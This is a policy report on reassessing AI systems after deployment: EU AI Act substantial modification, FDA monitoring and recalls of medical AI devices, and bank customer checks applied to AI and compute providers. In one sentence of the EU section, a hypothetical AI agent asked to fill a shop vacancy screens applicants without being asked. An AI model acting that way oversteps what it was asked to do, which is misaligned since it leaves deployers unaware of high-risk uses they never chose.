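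Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. They must update this assessment if relevant elements change during use, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is the Act's clearest instruction to customers to revisit their own earlier judgement.

Monitoring matters because a system can become less reliable without anyone modifying it. For example, a retailer might open shops in a new region where applicants describe their experience in terms the recruitment tool handles badly. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, so the change in applicants does not trigger a new assessment. If monitoring shows that the tool no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The correction may itself be a substantial modification.

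### The recruitment example

CERRE considers a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. The retailer's human resources (HR) department then also uses it to evaluate staff for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or test the tool, and adds a feature that judges candidates from video recordings.

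In CERRE's view, these changes together are likely to be a substantial modification unless the first assessment accounted for them. Promotion is a separate high-risk use under the Act, and the new data and the video feature may change how well the tool works and whom it harms. The retailer becomes the provider because it made the changes.

CERRE then considers four smaller changes and leaves them open. The wording of the definition favours an answer for some of them.

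| Change | Who makes it | Does it reopen the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion decisions, staff records and video analysis | Retailer | Very likely, unless the first assessment anticipated them |
| Use for every job the company advertises | Retailer | Unclear |
| Regular retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Retailer | No, if the vendor planned for it and the results stay within the planned limits; otherwise unclear |
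| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Unclear; it depends on which settings the vendor assessed |
| A newer underlying model that significantly changes accuracy | Vendor | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it |

Using the tool for every job extends its purpose within the same high-risk use, and CERRE asks for guidance on how far a purpose can be extended in this way. The vendor tested the tool on applicants for shop jobs, which provides little evidence of how well it ranks accountants. The Act also defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use, which favours a new assessment. But the retailer has not changed the software, so it could argue that there has been no "change to an AI system". That argument would not help it much if the vendor's instructions limit the tool to entry-level jobs, because the retailer would still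 be breaching its duty to follow them.

Even routine retraining on new data of the same kind can change how the tool treats different groups. For example, women might make up 48 per cent of the shortlist before retraining and 41 per cent afterwards, with a similar pool of applicants. If the vendor's documentation allows for retraining by customers and sets a limit on such shifts, the retailer can check the result against that limit. Without a documented limit, the retailer has to decide for itself whether the drop affects compliance.

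The retailer changes the scoring weights on a settings page that the vendor supplied, so it can reasonably assume that the vendor expected customers to change them. But a vendor that allows any weight between 0 and 100 has probably not tested every combination. The vendor could avoid this problem by testing a range of settings and allowing only those.

Of the four changes, the new underlying model is the most likely to require a new assessment, because it significantly changes the tool's accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements. An improvement in average accuracy doesn't help the vendor much, since the tool may still have become worse for some applicants. The vendor remains the provider and has to do any new assessment, but it can only do so if it knows about the change, and model companies don't always announce their updates. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring the provider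 of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the provider needs, and the Digital Omnibus added AI models to the supplies it covers.

A vendor may want to try the new model on a few real applicants first. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a trial inside a live product counts as research on the new version, which the Act largely exempts, or already as use of the modified system. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but Article 60 allows supervised testing of high-risk systems in those conditions, with requirements that include a testing plan and the consent of the people involved.

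Small changes can also add up. If each monthly retraining lowers the tool's accuracy for older applicants by 0.3 percentage points, the loss after a year is 3.6 points. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. The check would have to compare the current system with the one the provider originally assessed, since a comparison with last month's version would show a loss of only 0.3 points.

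The paper generally favours leaving routine updates alone and warns that a strict rule could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, though the author takes sole responsibility for the paper's views. Its suggestion of a periodic check carries more weight because such a check would add to companies' work.

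### How one update can degrade other systems

In CERRE's second example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own conformity assessment, and each works acceptably by itself. The hospital connects them so that the output of one becomes an input to the next:

- The first estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation.
- The second suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients rated high-risk.
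- The third watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It reacts to smaller changes in high-risk patients and tolerates larger ones in low-risk patients, to limit false alarms.
- The fourth helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from the third system's estimates.

The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification.

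But the anaesthesia and alarm systems were validated with the old scores. Suppose the risk score used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 150 that way. If the other 50 move to the low-risk group, the ward system will raise an alarm for them only after a larger deterioration. These patients may well be healthier than the old score suggested, but nobody has checked whether the looser alarm setting is safe for them, because its makers chose it for a low-risk group that did not include such patients. A late alarm may also lead the bed system to suggest discharging a patient too early.

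The other three vendors have not changed their products, so they have no reason under Article 3(23) to assess them again. The risk-score vendor's monitoring should cover interactions with other systems where relevant, but the vendor may not know which systems the hospital has connected to its score. The hospital, which does know, could run the new scores through those systems on past patients before switching over and compare the alarms with the earlier ones. The Act does not clearly assign that job to anyone, and CERRE treats the division of responsibility as an open question.

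### Why general-purpose assistants fit badly

A company that builds a recruitment tool on top of a general-purpose AI system fairly clearly becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c) if the tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. This is because the company has given the system a high-risk purpose.

It is much less clear what happens when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and some of them work in HR. An HR employee asks it to summarise a CV. A month later, a colleague asks for a table comparing five candidates' skills and degrees. Then someone asks which three to interview. No manager decided to use AI for recruitment, and there may be no single day on which the company's use became high-risk.

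The rule on substantial modification can't settle whether a general assistant must be assessed when an employee asks it a new kind of question, because the rule compares a system with the version and purpose that were assessed. An assistant that was not sold as high-risk has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare it with. Article 25(1)(c) doesn't need an earlier assessment, but it does need a change of intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales materials and documentation. The employee's question doesn't change any of those documents.

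The threshold is hard to set. CERRE warns that a low one could turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems. It also gives the example of university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand. With a high threshold, however, an assistant that nobody has assessed for recruitment could help reject thousands of applicants. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, which might cover summarising a CV, but ranking candidates looks much harder to exempt.

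The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more of the burden on the assistant's supplier. If the supplier's materials present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system as high-risk from the start. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the supplier's examples or advertising promoted them, for example if the terms ruled out recruitment but an advertisement showed the assistant screening CVs.

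Under this approach, a supplier could either assess its assistant for high-risk uses or clearly exclude them. An assessment would provide a baseline for judging later changes. Most suppliers would probably choose exclusion, because it is much cheaper and would release them from the duty to help a customer who takes on the provider's role. The company whose HR staff gradually started using the assistant to rank candidates would then have to meet the provider's obligations without a right to the supplier's help.

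AI agents make the problem harder because they can plan and use tools without a person choosing each step. An agent told to "fill the vacancy in the Leeds shop" might screen applicants even though nobody asked it to. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from a system's own behaviour. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover agents and connected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify such a system, but not to determine who should have noticed and assessed it.

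### When fine-tuning makes a customer a model provider

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. A customer who fine-tunes such a model can become the provider of the modified model if the change is significant enough. The indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is a modification that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

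Few customers will come anywhere near it. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text, often about three-quarters of an English word). Take a model with 100 billion parameters whose original training used 10^25 operations. One third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. If a customer fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, the calculation is:

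6 × 10^11 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^18 operations

The customer is roughly 550,000 times below the threshold and would have to train on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach it. If it made five passes through the data instead of one, it would still be more than 100,000 times below.

The threshold spares thousands of small firms from documenting models they have barely altered. But it is a poor guide to safety, as Guo and colleagues showed in experiments with only 100 harmless examples.

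A customer below the threshold may still have to carry out an assessment, because the rules on high-risk systems have no minimum amount of computation. Fine-tuning the model inside its recruitment tool on a few hundred old hiring decisions would take far too little computation to make the retailer a model provider. But if the training makes the tool less accurate for some applicants and the vendor had not planned for that change, the retailer may have made a substantial modification to the recruitment system.

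Even a customer above the threshold may be exempt from a model provider's duties if it uses the modified model only internally. CERRE lists the conditions: the model must not be essential to a product or service for others, affect people's rights or pose systemic risk. An internal model can gradually become essential to a service for others, so this exemption can lapse even if the model itself doesn't change.

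### The position in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and asylum |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
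| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus did not delay the Act's articles on reassessment and post-market monitoring, but these articles have little to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. Other laws, including those on medical devices, still apply in the meantime.

Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a vendor puts a recruitment tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council explain that the vendor can keep selling new copies of the same model without certification as long as the design stays the same. A recital in the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. For these tools, such a modification would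 therefore lead to a first assessment, not a second one. The exemption gives vendors a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even when an update would make it fairer or more accurate.

Most of the guidance on these rules is unfinished, though the July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are final. The draft guidelines on high-risk classification were open for comments until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), and are not binding. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. It must also write guidelines on substantial modification and deployers' duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for providers' monitoring plans.

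Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. A vendor preparing a recruitment tool for December 2027 may therefore have to choose the scope of its first assessment before it knows which later updates the Commission will consider substantial.

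## What happened when medical AI was approved once and then used for years?

The EU's reassessment rules for high-risk AI are still untested, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been authorising medical devices that contain AI since 1995. Two studies, each covering more than 900 of these devices, found that manufacturers had recalled 5 to 6 per cent, often within a year or two of authorisation. Researchers know much less about how well the other devices still work, because few manufacturers have reported a plan to measure it.

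### How the FDA clears a device

About 1,450 AI devices have FDA authorisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most are used in radiology, cardiology and neurology. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices fall in the middle class. Their manufacturers usually get clearance through a "510(k)" notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

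510(k) clearance doesn't require the manufacturer to test the device on patients. The older device used for comparison may have been cleared the same way, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes this criticism and counts three devices whose effect on patients' health has been tested.

The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Changes to a high-risk device generally need a supplement to its approval. These rules apply to changes the manufacturer makes. If a hospital starts using a tool on much older patients, the software hasn't changed, so the manufacturer has nothing to submit.

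### Changes the FDA approves in advance

AI developers expect to retrain their products, and a new submission each time would be slow. In 2019 the FDA proposed a "predetermined change control plan", and Congress wrote the idea into law in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and can later make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA finalised its advice on plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. For an invented tool that finds tumours on lung scans, they might be:

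- **Planned changes:** the manufacturer will retrain the tool once a year so that it works with new models of scanner.
- **Method:** it will test each retrained version on 2,000 new scans from at least five hospitals, and release it only if it finds 92 per cent of confirmed tumours on both old and new scanners.
- **Impact assessment:** retraining should help with new scanners but could make the tool worse on old ones, which is why the test covers each kind separately.

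If a retrained version finds only 91 per cent of tumours on the old scanners, the plan does not allow its release. The EU's exemption for planned changes works similarly. However, some EU providers assess their own systems, while the FDA reads every plan before authorising the device.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and its manufacturer used such a plan for future changes.

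A plan cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw or give the device a new intended use. It also does not address changes in the device's surroundings, such as a hospital taking scans differently.

### What the recall studies found

A recall can mean removing a device from use or correcting it, for example with a software fix. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also collected problem reports from the FDA and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries.

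| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices had their recall within 458 days |
| Recalls and prior testing | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported clinical validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

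Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls, with some devices recalled more than once. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of them. The share of recalls that came in the first year was about double the share for all 510(k) devices. An estimated 3.4 per cent of AI devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1 per cent in the next two years and 1.7 per cent in the two after that.

This pattern suggests that many recalls corrected faults that were already present at clearance but were missed. Drift would more likely produce recalls that stay level or increase as a device ages. But recalls are a poor way to find drift. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so its figures would not include a company that noticed its model getting worse and quietly retrained it. Devices cleared after 2022 also had little time to develop problems.

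The link between prior testing and recalls is less certain than the table suggests. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices, missing information about clinical studies was associated with a 39 per cent higher rate of recall, but the 95 per cent interval ranged from a rate 16 per cent lower to one about three and a half times as high. Even when devices had clinical studies, the studies often provided little evidence relevant to a hospital with unusual patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, and only two of the 13 gave results by age group.

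Problems with how people used a device had one of the stronger links to recall. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem. Ren and colleagues suggest that such problems may arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those of the original tests. This could mean that the use drifted over time or that the device was a poor match from the start. The estimate of this link is very uncertain, and a reported problem may have been the reason for the recall rather than an early warning of it.

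The researchers also found no matching user or manufacturer report, and no safety notice, for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* points out that regulators first designed this kind of reporting for hardware such as stents and hip implants. A surgeon can see that an implant has broken, but a radiologist who sees a few missed tumours can't tell that the tool's miss rate has risen from 8 to 12 per cent.

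### A model that got worse without changing

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review which found that only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have had plans that a hospital choosing between products could not have found in their public documents.

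The clearest measurements of decline come from research models. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict sudden kidney damage in patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients from low to high risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

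This kind of error matters when staff act on the predicted risk itself. Suppose a hospital orders extra blood tests for everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent. If the model starts predicting a 12 per cent risk for patients whose true risk is 7 per cent, the hospital will test many people who don't need it. Checking only how well the model ranks patients by risk would not reveal the error. The models in the study were not FDA-cleared products, so the study shows that an unchanged model can become less accurate, but not how often cleared devices do.

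### Why hospitals and manufacturers struggle to measure decline

Measuring accuracy means comparing predictions with what was actually wrong with the patients. Dolin and colleagues note that this information is often late, expensive or missing. A prediction that a patient will develop cancer within five years can't be proved wrong until the five years have passed. Researchers can use an earlier substitute, such as readmission within 30 days instead of the result at 90 days, but the substitute can itself become less reliable over time.

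Treatment can also change the outcome that the tool predicted. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40 of them would do so if nobody acted. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 20 of the 40 cases. The records would list 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so the tool would look half as precise as it did in tests where nobody acted on its warnings. If the manufacturer retrains it on these records, the tool may learn that such patients are at low risk. The hospital could hide some warnings from staff to get a fair comparison, but that could mean withholding useful treatment.

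A manufacturer knows how it tested its tool, but hospitals hold the scans, treatment records and outcomes. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes how the manufacturer of a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease could regularly compare new images with those from its clinical validation. The manufacturer would first need technical access to the hospitals' images and a way to protect patients' privacy. A single hospital may have too few cases to notice a decline in the tool's performance, and hospitals may not be able to combine their records.

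### The statistical tests that researchers propose

Dolin and colleagues criticise clinicians' current checks, which are occasional, manual and usually based on average accuracy. They propose formal tests that compare data from before and after deployment and have a known false alarm rate. The first step is to test for three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | What changes | Example | Does the test need confirmed outcomes? |
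|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The patients or the data going into the tool | A clinic begins to see older patients | No |
| Label shift | How common the condition is | Flu season | Usually, though some methods can estimate the change without them |
| Concept drift | The relationship between the data and the outcome | A new treatment makes the same symptoms less dangerous | Yes |

A test for covariate shift is therefore the easiest to run, and it can give an early warning. But it can't show whether the new patients have made the tool less accurate, and it will miss concept drift if the patients look the same as before.

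If there has been a change, the next step is to test accuracy. The test starts from the assumption that *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*, where *M*₀ is the accuracy before deployment, *M*₁ is the accuracy now, and *τ* is the largest acceptable drop. It raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption.

For example, a hospital might accept a drop of 3 percentage points in the accuracy of a tool that was right in 90 per cent of 1,000 cases before deployment. If the tool is right in 84 per cent of a new sample, its measured accuracy has dropped by 6 points, 3 more than allowed. With 200 new cases, the standard error of the drop is about 2.8 points, so the excess is only 1.1 standard errors. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate raises an alarm only if the excess is at least 1.64 standard errors. With 1,000 new cases, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the excess is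 2.0 standard errors, so the test raises the alarm. A hospital that confirms 50 diagnoses a month would need 20 months to collect 1,000 cases.

The researchers suggest reducing this delay by choosing the most informative cases for doctors to confirm. They also want tests for large declines in accuracy within patient groups. If accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent for a tenth of patients and stays the same for the rest, the average falls only to 88 per cent, which the hospital in the example would accept.

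Another option is a model that keeps updating itself as patients change. Dolin and colleagues object that it would need a steady supply of confirmed outcomes, and that an auditor would have no fixed version to examine. They argue for their own proposal and work out its tests, but they have not shown that it catches declines in performance in working hospitals. The proposal covers only predictive tools, not generative AI such as language models.

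### Where the FDA stands

By early December 2026, the FDA had not settled on a general rule for monitoring how AI devices perform in use. In September 2025 it issued a *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which acknowledges that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. The request asks hospitals and companies what they measure and what prompts them to look more closely, and says that it does not propose any change of policy.

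A second paper followed on 18 August 2026, this time on generative AI. As of June, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on it. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating benchmark tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of a device's answers. Under current quality rules, a design change prompts new checks after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any change to its design.

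Lenz, a regulatory expert at a law firm, says the FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The new monitoring duties might also require new legal powers. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs such powers to oversee AI devices after deployment.

Thirty-one years after the first authorisation, the FDA is still paying for work on how to measure whether medical AI devices keep working. The most practical step so far is its contract with ECRI, a non-profit that works on patient safety. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor how the devices perform in use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, and he gave no timetable.

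### Would heavier duties keep useful tools from patients?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to helpful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, who would pay for much of the monitoring, but the concern is fair. If a tool finds cancers that doctors miss, delaying it by a year harms patients, and recall databases will not record that harm. A small hospital might also decide not to buy a tool if it had to employ someone to check it.

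The objection is stronger against more testing before release than against monitoring afterwards. Monitoring lets patients use the tool while evidence is collected, and the trade the FDA is considering could bring some tools to market sooner. Lee and colleagues mention a middle course: a clearance would lapse after a set time unless the manufacturer supplied confirming data. That would put the cost on manufacturers whose products had little evidence at the start.

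None of this protects patients unless someone acts on bad results. In the same study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the researchers stopped collecting data, and 20 had been open for more than three years. A regulator that clears devices earlier because it expects to correct them later would need to close recalls faster than that.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Some of this experience should apply to almost any AI product. Recalls were most common soon after clearance, so providers have reason to watch a new model or customer most closely in the first months. The split between manufacturers and hospitals also resembles the one between AI providers and deployers.

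Schabacker's advice to hospitals could also apply to a bank or recruitment firm that uses a language model. He wants hospitals to settle who can override a device, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides that it is safe to use again. He also doubts that a human check helps much unless the hospital knows what the reviewer is looking for and audits how often the reviewer catches serious errors.

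Other methods depend on the device having one job. The lung tool's change plan works because everyone agrees that it should find tumours, and a later biopsy can show whether it did. Traditional evaluation suits a single task and works badly for hundreds or thousands, as Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a paper mainly by Google staff. A general assistant may summarise a patient's notes and later explain a diet. Its maker can't set a pass mark for every task, and there may be no later event that proves an answer right or wrong.

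Comparing old and new data is also less informative for a general assistant. Its users learn what it can do and change what they ask, so a test for covariate shift might raise an alarm every month even when nothing is wrong. A provider would have to judge which changes matter. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues suggest starting with the system's most important uses and combining automated grading with expert review.

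A deployer can regain some of the advantages of a medical device by giving a general model a narrow job. As long as the translation firm uses its model only for product manuals, a translator can cover the whole job by checking a sample each month. Once staff also use the model for email and asylum interviews, the firm learns very little from that check about most of the work.

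## What do bank customer checks teach providers of AI and computing power?

Banking is a closer model than medical regulation for an AI provider that has to decide whom to serve and when to review them again, because banks approve customers rather than products. The banks' record supports reviewing risky customers more often and keeping good files, but it gives little reason to think that monitoring catches most wrongdoing.

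### How a bank keeps checking a customer

The international standard for bank customer checks comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989. Its Recommendation 10 asks countries to require banks to identify each customer and the people who own it, understand what the account is for, and keep comparing transactions with what they know about the customer. Banks must also keep customer information up to date, especially for higher-risk customers.

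Suppose an importer of garden furniture opens an account. The bank gives it a risk rating based on its owners, its business, the countries it trades with and the services it wants. The bank also records the activity it expects, such as payments of about $200,000 a month to suppliers in Vietnam. Software compares each payment with the importer's usual behaviour and with known patterns of money laundering, and raises an alert if a payment looks odd. An investigator then closes the alert, passes it to the staff who handle customer checks, or reports the customer to a national authority.

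Banks also review customers at fixed intervals, commonly every year for high-risk customers, every three years for medium-risk and every five for low-risk. These intervals are customary, and FATF does not prescribe them. Banks bring the next review forward after an event such as a change of owner, which also led OpenAI to reconsider its contract with Cursor. If the bank doesn't hear of the event, a low-risk furniture importer sold in its first year as a customer could go another four years without a review, because its payments may look the same if the new owners keep buying from the same suppliers.

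### What changed in the US in 2026

US rules let each bank decide how often to repeat its checks, but are more specific about owners. A company's "beneficial owners" are the people who own at least 25 per cent of it, directly or indirectly, plus one person who manages or controls it. From May 2018, banks had to identify these people and verify their identities each time a company opened a new account.

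The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the rules, relaxed this requirement on 13 February 2026. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) lets a bank limit the check to three occasions:

- the company opens its first account with the bank;
- the bank learns facts that reasonably cast doubt on the information it holds;
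- the bank's own risk procedures call for a new check.

FinCEN once considered the opening of a new account a convenient time to collect current information. Banks objected that large customers often open several accounts on the same day. Tying checks to new accounts also had little to do with risk, since a company with ten accounts went through ten checks, while one that never opened a second account might go through only one.

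The new triggers depend on what the bank notices. Even when its risk procedures call for a new check, the bank may rely on the information it already has if the customer confirms, in writing or just verbally, that it is still correct. This saves honest customers paperwork but won't expose a customer who hid the real owner the first time.

On 17 November FinCEN proposed making the relief permanent. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes this because collecting the same information repeatedly had little value and greatly inconvenienced customers. The proposal also confirms that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work if other risk factors justify it. WilmerHale considers that part more controversial and warns banks that a future administration may examine their reasons for asking. An AI provider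 that collects identity documents to prevent cyberattacks should expect governments to find other uses for them.

Banks also have less information to check a customer's answers against. Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, reports that the administration has eliminated most of the beneficial ownership reporting that US companies would have had to do.

### What the checks find

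According to a paper published by Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, roughly 70 to 95 per cent of alerts are false. Only 2 to 10 per cent of alerts lead to a report, and police can make immediate use of fewer than one report in ten, so 1,000 alerts would produce 20 to 100 reports, with fewer than ten of immediate use. Such data is hard to collect, according to the paper.

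US banks and other financial companies filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service opened 11.7 per cent of that year's investigations because of a report from a financial company, but 88.6 per cent of their new cases had at least one report connected to the main suspect. The reports seem to help much more with investigating a known suspect than with finding a new one. The 88.6 per cent figure needs some care, because it includes the reports that banks must file on any cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not.

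This suggests that it may be worth AI providers keeping records of who used a model, and for what, even if monitoring rarely produces useful alerts. After an attack, investigators could use those records to identify the account involved. Providers lose much of that benefit under zero data retention.

The low figure of 11.7 per cent has also become an argument for scrapping the system. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that if reports mostly help once police already suspect someone, police could get the same records with a warrant. That is a serious objection to mass reporting, but the figure of 275 investigations is weak. Anthony estimated the total of 2,631 IRS investigations from earlier years and seems to have counted only those that began with a suspicious activity report. Including investigations that began with any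 other kind of report gives about 308. He also compares the reports with one agency's investigations, although 464 agencies can search the database.

The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful banks' reports are, so a better number may not exist. Without that information, FinCEN can't tell banks which of their reports helped, and banks have trouble improving their alerts.

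The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of the criminal proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. The estimate is old, the total laundered is necessarily uncertain, and the figure does not account for crimes that the checks deterred.

Authorities do much better when they start with a known theft. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud recover money sent abroad. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses through the program, and foreign partners froze half of that money. A prompt, specific complaint is far easier to act on than a faint pattern among millions of ordinary payments. AI providers could cheaply give outsiders an easy way to report a customer's misuse, with staff who can suspend the account the same day.

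### What the checks cost, and who loses an account

Federally regulated US banks and credit unions spend between $3.7 billion and $5.4 billion a year on their compliance programmes, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule. The average is about $598,700 per institution. FinCEN based its estimates on the methods of older surveys and says reliable data is scarce. In January 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, was still proposing to ask banks what they spend, according to Orrick's *FDIC requests comments on proposed survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026).

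Anthony uses a much higher figure, $59 billion a year for all 335,000 financial institutions that file reports. The figure comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so benefits if the problem looks large.

Checking who customers are accounted for 29 per cent of compliance costs on average at 11 banks that GAO studied using data from 2018, about the same share as reporting suspicious and other activity.

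The results look modest compared with the spending. The IRS says the teams of investigators who review suspicious activity reports across the country seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years. That equals only 2 to 4 per cent of what banks and credit unions would have spent in the same period, by FinCEN's estimate. The seizures are only part of the benefit, since other agencies also use the reports and the checks may keep some criminals away from banks.

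The cost of a review can also decide who gets an account. If a yearly review of a high-risk customer costs a bank $3,000 and the account earns it $2,000 a year, the bank loses money even if every payment is lawful. Dropping whole groups of customers instead of managing the risk each one poses is called "de-risking". The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that profitability was the main factor. Small money transfer companies and charities working in dangerous countries were among the worst affected.

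Nobody knows how many people lose access to banking because of customer checks. FinCEN notes that about 5.6 million US households had no bank account in 2023, but treats this as an upper limit, since it is unclear how many of those households lack an account because of the checks.

An AI provider would face the same calculation. A careful yearly review of a two-person security firm could cost more than the firm pays for the model, so the provider might refuse the firm and keep a large customer whose use of the model is more worrying. The provider can reduce this problem by reviewing riskier customers more closely, as FinCEN wants banks to do. But if its first risk rating wrongly marks a customer as harmless, that customer will be among those that get the least attention afterwards.

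### From bank accounts to computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks by companies that rent out computing power, and worked out how the checks might apply. Microsoft had already called for such checks in AI. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

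The checks would apply only to projects above a threshold of total computing operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, so the checks would have covered only a handful of projects. The provider could calculate the total from the hours of chip use on the customer's bill, without looking at the customer's data. For a project above the threshold, it would verify the company, its directors and its owners against government registers, and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. It would report to the government any customer who matched a high-risk profile.

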